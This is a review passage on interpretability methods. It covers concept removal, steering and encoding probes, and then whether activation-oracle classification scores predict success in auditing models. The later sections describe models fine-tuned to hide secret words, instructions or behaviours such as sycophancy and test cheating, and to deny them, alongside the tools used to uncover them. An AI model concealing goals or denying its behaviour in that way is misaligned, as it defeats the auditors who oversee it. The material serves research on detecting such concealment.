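Newer methods change the activation less. Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), computes directions from the average activation of each class and removes them in a single step. *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for the smallest average change that removes all linear information about a property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with these methods. Each table cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

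| Property | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With repeated projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. The newer methods removed at most 45 directions instead of several hundred, and with them targeted removal always did more damage than random removal. The apparent loss from removing grammatical relations shrank from 85 points to 15 or 7. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues couldn't get the original data for named entities, so the 11-point loss for that property still comes from the older method.

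More precise removal methods don't solve the problem of correlated properties. The worked example already used mean projection. LEACE would turn each activation $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(0, a_2 - 0.6a_1)$, which leaves past-tense stories at 0.4 on the second entry, still below the model's threshold. Any method that removes all linear information about tense must give past and present sentences the same average activation, so it has to remove the part of the story entry that correlates with tense.

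A newer method, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second property that the researcher wants to protect. In the example, protecting the story property would put past-tense stories at about 0.63, and every prediction would be right again. But the researcher has to know which property to protect.

Researchers can also change the property's value instead of removing it, for instance by making a past-tense activation look like a present-tense one. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found such edits far more reliable than removal. It scored methods on how thoroughly they changed the target property and how little they disturbed others. There was a tradeoff between the two, and no method was reliable at every layer.

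### Good detectors that steer badly

If a probe's direction is one the model uses, pushing activations along it should change what the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts on two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to detect a concept in a text and then steer the model to write about it. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines how well a response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. A poor result on any of the three lowers the score sharply.

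| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are almost equally good detectors, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The two sparse autoencoder rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the choice of feature. Choosing the feature that detects best raised the AUC by 0.22 and slightly lowered the steering score.

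Detection was also easier than it looks, since a classifier that only counted the words in the text had an AUC of 0.914. A direction can have a strong effect and still get a low steering score if it ruins the text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from sparse autoencoders by using labelled data to select and describe the features, so the autoencoders' poor results in *AxBench* came partly from how it chose the features.

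*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, on four models. Every probe was 100% accurate on its test data, yet using the probes to make a model bring up a topic took large edits, and the text often became repetitive. The logit lens, which translates an activation into next-word probabilities using the model's own output layer, got better results with smaller edits. The measure of success favoured the logit lens, because it was whether a particular word or phrase appeared. Asking the model to discuss the topic produced more coherent text than every method tested.

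Bhalla and colleagues blame the probes' results on correlated features in the training data. They found that the directions from sparse autoencoders were somewhat similar to the probes' but nearly perpendicular to the logit lens's. They suggest that autoencoders and probes both tend to capture information about words the model has already read, while the logit lens captures what it is about to write. For example, a direction that records an earlier mention of yoga may do little to make the model mention yoga again.

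How a probe is trained can also determine whether editing activations along its direction improves the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compared linear probes trained on Llama-2-7B with and without a penalty on large weights. The probe without the penalty fitted its training data best, but editing along its direction left the error in the model's output at 13.7, the same as with no edit. Editing along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. In this test, the unpenalised probe also did poorly on new examples, which revealed the problem. In a second test, based on a hidden Markov model, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate on new examples, but editing along its direction still had no effect. The activations varied very little along the useless directions in both tests, so low variation is a warning sign even when a probe is accurate.

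Part of a probe's direction may affect the output even if the rest doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* used a sparse autoencoder to break down Bürger and colleagues' truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Disabling features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Disabling the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and disabling random features changed 1%.

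### How much of the activation a property explains

Classification accuracy can't show which of two properties shapes an activation more, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability* instead predicts the activation from a list of known properties. Its error is the share of variation between activations that those properties don't explain.

A property's contribution is how much this share rises when the experimenter refits the probe without that property. If word identity already accounts for everything that part of speech explains, leaving out part of speech won't change the share.

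In one speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Yet the share of variation in the activations left unexplained rose more when speech sounds were left out than when the speaker was. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, probes could still read speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds explained almost none of the variation there. In BERT, words explained more of the variation than syntax did, but syntax explained some that fixed word vectors couldn't.

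Comparing the same property across models is safer than comparing different properties, because a property described with more numbers can explain more. In one speech model's encoding probe, cutting the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 reduced their contribution to about 57% of what it had been.

*Beyond Decodability* states that the method can't establish causes. A property could explain much of the variation in the activations without affecting the model's output, and one that explains little could determine it. The encoding probe still helps with the problem in the worked example, because it can estimate how much tense contributes beyond its overlap with stories.

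### What an intervention establishes

How far an intervention supports the step from "can be read" to "is used" depends on the kind of change.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the property does more damage than removing random directions | The model used something in the removed directions, possibly a correlated property |
| The same, and probes can still read the likely correlated properties as well as before | The model probably used the property itself |
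| Pushing along the direction produces the behaviour | Later layers respond to the direction, but may not rely on it in ordinary text |
| Changing only the property's value, to one taken from a matched sentence, changes the output to fit | The model used the property to produce that output |
| Removing the property changes nothing | The model didn't need the removed information at that layer, but may have used it earlier or rebuilt it later |

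For tense, a matched pair could be "The guard who smiled waits by the door" and the same sentence with "waited". If the experimenter swaps the two sentences' activation values along the tense direction and the model continues the first sentence with "and watched" instead of "and watches", the direction affects the tense of what the model writes. The swap should not change the rest of the continuation, and a swap along a random direction should not change the tense.

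A conclusion about whether a model uses this information covers only the layer, token, prompts and output tested. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes were almost perfect at every layer of two models, but that editing along a single probed direction had the intended effect in only one.

Among the properties in the oracle's training tasks, sentiment has some of the best evidence that the model uses it, which comes from the removal experiments on film reviews. The interventions on truth are harder to interpret because truth and probability are closely correlated.

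## Whether these scores predict success in auditing

An auditor wants to know what a model conceals, or why it did something. If an oracle that scores 90% on held-out classification is usually better at finding secrets than one that scores 70%, developers can use these tests, which are easy to run, to choose between oracles, even if nobody needs the classifications themselves, such as the tense of a sentence. The best evidence would come from scoring many oracles on both kinds of task and comparing the rankings. The studies below mostly compare a few oracles at a time, and their results are mixed.

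Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep three kinds of secret. One set of Gemma-2-9B models hints at a secret word without saying it. Other Gemma models answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A Llama-3.3-70B model follows an extra instruction, given in encoded form, without ever revealing it. The oracle received a model's activations on a prompt demanding the secret and answered one direct question about them.

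It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For the hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. It got the user's gender right 97% of the time. On two of the three secrets, it also did at least as well as the best method that uses only the model's text.

On a fourth task, the oracle read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. An agent then used the oracle's answers to work out what the fine-tuning had taught. The oracle and an existing method both averaged about 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject of the training (such as finance) but not that the advice in it was bad. A higher grade may not have been possible for most of these models, because only one of the six gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate.

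### Useful for training, or useful as a test

Karvonen and colleagues also compared four training setups: no training, questions about system prompts only, those questions plus classification tasks, and the full mixture, which adds predicting nearby words. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

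This is good evidence that the added tasks help train an oracle for auditing. Adding them increased both the number and the variety of examples, but variety seems to matter too. In the experiment that held the total at 400,000 examples, replacing many of the yes/no questions with word prediction improved most results.

A task can be useful for training an oracle without being a useful test of it. Training on questions about tense might teach an oracle to use activations at all. But once several oracles have learned this, the one that identifies tense most accurately may be no better than the others at finding secrets.

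The twelve combinations include held-out classification, so classification and auditing scores did tend to rise together as the mixture grew. But extra training could raise both, even if neither predicts the other among oracles with the same training. Other results from the same experiments suggest that the link is loose:

- The oracle trained only on system prompts was worse at held-out classification than the full oracle. Yet on all three secrets, it came within the standard error of the best earlier method that looks inside the model. (On Qwen3-8B, the same narrow training gave poor results on secret words.)
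- On the secret word, that narrow oracle's accuracy rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received one well-chosen activation instead of the whole prompt's.
- Taking activations from 75% of the way through the model instead of 50% made the oracle worse at all three secrets, but hardly affected classification.

Classification scores would therefore have given a developer little reason to choose the layer that was better for finding secrets.

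When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle's scores on yes/no questions and on open-ended questions sometimes moved in opposite directions. Tuning an oracle for the best classification score could therefore make it worse at the open-ended questions an auditor is more likely to ask. The learning rate the researchers chose wasn't the best one for classification, and they blame this for Haiku's somewhat low classification scores. Haiku's oracle was still far better than the others at recovering facts about invented people. This trade-off between classification and open-ended scores may not be general, since the full oracle for Gemma-2-9B performed about equally well at all but the highest learning rate.

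### Questions closer to an auditor's

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues tested the released Qwen3 oracles on three tasks in which text inversion couldn't help. The oracles were at or near chance on all three.

On arithmetic problems, the oracle had to predict the target model's answer before the model wrote it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. Chalnev's verbalizer did the same.

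In the test with missing facts, the oracle almost never distinguished complete problems from incomplete ones. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

The sycophancy test used dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B changes its answer when the user hints at a preference. The model then justifies the new answer in its written reasoning without mentioning the user. The oracle detected this with an AUC of 0.60, well below the probe's. But the dataset had only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. If the AUC was computed from 20 responses, its 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the oracle could have been no better than chance or could have been a fairly good detector.

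The oracle showed more ability on a fourth task, explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues chose points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. They then discarded the cases a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%, roughly 100 of 2,300.

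To find out what those answers relied on, they tested 15 pieces of reasoning, editing the earlier text so that the model would change course for a different reason while the words the oracle read stayed the same. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, the new answer restated a keyword from just before those words. In one, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edit made it check the last digit instead. The oracle received activations only for ". Wait," and correctly reported the new method, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before that text.

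The oracle must have got some information from the activations in these cases, since the words it read hadn't changed. But it may only have recovered the neighbouring words rather than the model's reason for doubt. An edit much further back in the reasoning would be a better test, if it still changed why the model hesitated. Many edits failed to do this, because the model often no longer changed course or did so for an unrelated reason.

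The form of the question also mattered. When the oracle had to choose among four possible reasons, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the words. That is a lead of only three questions out of 15, but it fits the earlier finding that oracles identify a secret word much more often when they have a list to choose from. With open questions, the most common problem was vagueness, and a judge called 49% of 77 answers vague or generic. A yes/no classification task can't detect this problem because it doesn't let the oracle give a vague answer.

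### How much of the failure was in the test

Bauer and colleagues argue that the tests made oracles look worse than they are, partly because of the scoring and partly because the oracles received too few activations.

The argument about scoring rests on their own sycophancy task, where the original oracle's tendency to answer "No" hid an AUC of 0.83. This shows that an oracle can pick up some signs of sycophancy, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result of 0.60, which was already an AUC. Either the small sample or differences in the prompts could account for much of the remaining gap.

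The argument about context is stronger. Jakkli and colleagues supplied only a handful of activations around the point where the model changed course. The oracle's explanations of such changes improved considerably when Bauer and colleagues supplied more activations. With about 20, the oracle matched Qwen3-8B with the full text, and with 50 it did better. An oracle that only reconstructed the text shouldn't beat a model that has all of it, unless it is also better at answering this kind of question. But the explanations based on 50 activations still averaged only 2.10 out of 5, too low for an auditor to rely on.

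AObench, the benchmark that Bauer and colleagues built in response, has eleven tasks.

| Task | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for identical words from different contexts |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details about the model's reasoning |
| Vagueness | Describe the reasoning specifically enough for someone to check it |
| Domain confusion | Identify the subject of the problem |
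| Missing information | Notice that a puzzle lacks a crucial fact |
| Sycophancy | Detect that the model is telling the user what they want to hear |
| Taboo | Name a secret word |
| Persona | Identify the instructions that shape the model's behaviour |
| MMLU prediction | Predict the multiple-choice answer the model would give if interrupted |
| Number prediction | Predict the numbers in a calculation |
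| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |

Only the domain task closely resembles the old classification tasks. It is also one of the least useful to an auditor, who can usually see what a problem is about.

Four changes to the training recipe raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.435. The largest single gain, to 0.310, came from replacing the questions about system prompts. A language model writes the new questions by splitting a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and asking about the second part. It tries to choose questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. The other three changes were training on text the target model wrote, supplying activations from five neighbouring layers, and adding the activations at greater strength.

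The new oracles invented fewer details, and their combined accuracy score on four of the tasks rose from 69% to 85%. They were also more specific, though their chance-adjusted specificity score was still only 0.205. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal but the gains in ease of use substantial. The oracles they trained for particular tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

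None of the four changes involved the classification data, so oracles trained on the same classification tasks can evidently differ a lot in the skills AObench measures. Running the old and new oracles on the seven held-out classification tasks would show whether the improvement also appears in those scores. If the scores hardly differed, a developer relying on them would have had no reason to adopt the new recipe.

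### A good classifier compares models

The oracle in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* scored between 84% and 93% on three held-out classification tasks. The researchers then used it to compare Qwen2.5-7B with three versions fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports.

The oracle read the difference between the two models' activations on 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had taught, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The table gives averages over five runs. The activation difference lens needs no training and combines several ways of turning an activation difference into text. The text-only agent couldn't see activations but could send the models up to five prompts.

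| Fine-tuned to give | Difference lens | Oracle | Verbalizer | Text-only agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

On average the oracle did much better than the text-only agent, so its high classification scores accompanied some success in auditing. But its grades ranged from 4.73 to 2.00. In Karvonen and colleagues' grading scheme, a grade near 5 means that the agent identified unsafe financial training, and 2 means that it identified the general subject but didn't find anything wrong with the advice. An auditor couldn't have predicted from the classification scores alone which of these results the oracle would produce.

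The difference lens got the best average in auditing, though it has no classification score because it doesn't answer questions. The verbalizer also beat the oracle on medical advice but did worse on average, possibly because its descriptions tended to begin with labels such as "Blog-style article tone". These labels recurred in nearly every description, and the agent took them for the main finding.

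One oracle and three fine-tuned models are too few to establish a correlation in either direction. The oracle had also been trained on activations from single models, whereas its input here was the difference between two models' activations. A test that classifies such differences, for instance by whether the change between two models concerns medicine, might be a better predictor.

### An oracle that misses one particular word

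Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the word from models that give hints and were fine-tuned without ordinary chat data. The last column also counts close associations, such as "tree" for "leaf".

| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or close association |
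|---|---|---|
| The unmodified model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on any fine-tuned model lowered the oracle's score by about 23 points. Training on a model with the same secret word lowered it by a further 36, so most of the loss was specific to that word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secret words, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. On models that had learned to refuse all requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences between oracles were smaller.

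Every oracle trained on the same questions. A plausible explanation is that every activation the "leaf" oracle trained on contained a trace of "leaf", but "leaf" was almost never the right answer. Training would then have rewarded the oracle for ignoring that trace.

The linear probes still found the hidden word inside these oracles with about 93% accuracy with activations from hints, almost the same as for the oracle trained on the unmodified model. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because only two fine-tuned models hid each word, and both supplied examples for training and testing, so a probe could have learned to recognise the models rather than the words. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem about similar probes on the target models. Their ablation is more convincing. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers made the missing word more probable again,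 which suggests that the oracle still contained the information but had learned not to report it.

An ordinary classification test would probably miss this fault. The held-out tasks cover subjects such as languages and news topics, and an oracle could answer all of them correctly and still be unable to output "leaf". The same could happen with a hidden loyalty that leaves a trace in everything a model does. An experimenter could test for this by giving a model a known secret, training an oracle on that model and checking whether the oracle reports the secret. Auditors can also avoid the problem by using an oracle trained on the original model, as Karvonen and colleagues do, which worked best in this study. The study covers only one 8-billion-parameter model and five words, so it is unclear how common such failures are.

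### From a correct reading to a finding

A tool that reads activations accurately may still not help an investigator. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny having it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model, either by chatting alone or by chatting and using one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

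With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding an activation oracle improved its results on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The most striking improvement was on a set of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, up from 1. But the most effective tools worked without access to the model's internals. The best one generated many varied passages for the model to continue and raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with tools that read or altered activations than with chat alone.

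Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that did well in separate tests often failed to help the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used them, and at other times it followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion from relevant evidence. When it audited a model that cheats on coding tests, one tool correctly pointed to the format of programming competitions, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might do better, but with this one, an oracle that reads activations more accurately might not increase the number of behaviours found.

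Oracles should also be compared with simply reading what the model wrote. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several methods on five tests of Qwen3.6-27B, including tests for sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. An activation oracle had an average AUC of 0.796, well above chance. A more capable language model that read only the transcript reached 0.828, and a version of Qwen itself, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour, reached 0.907. The activation oracle was trained to predict behaviour and reconstruct text, not on the classification suite.
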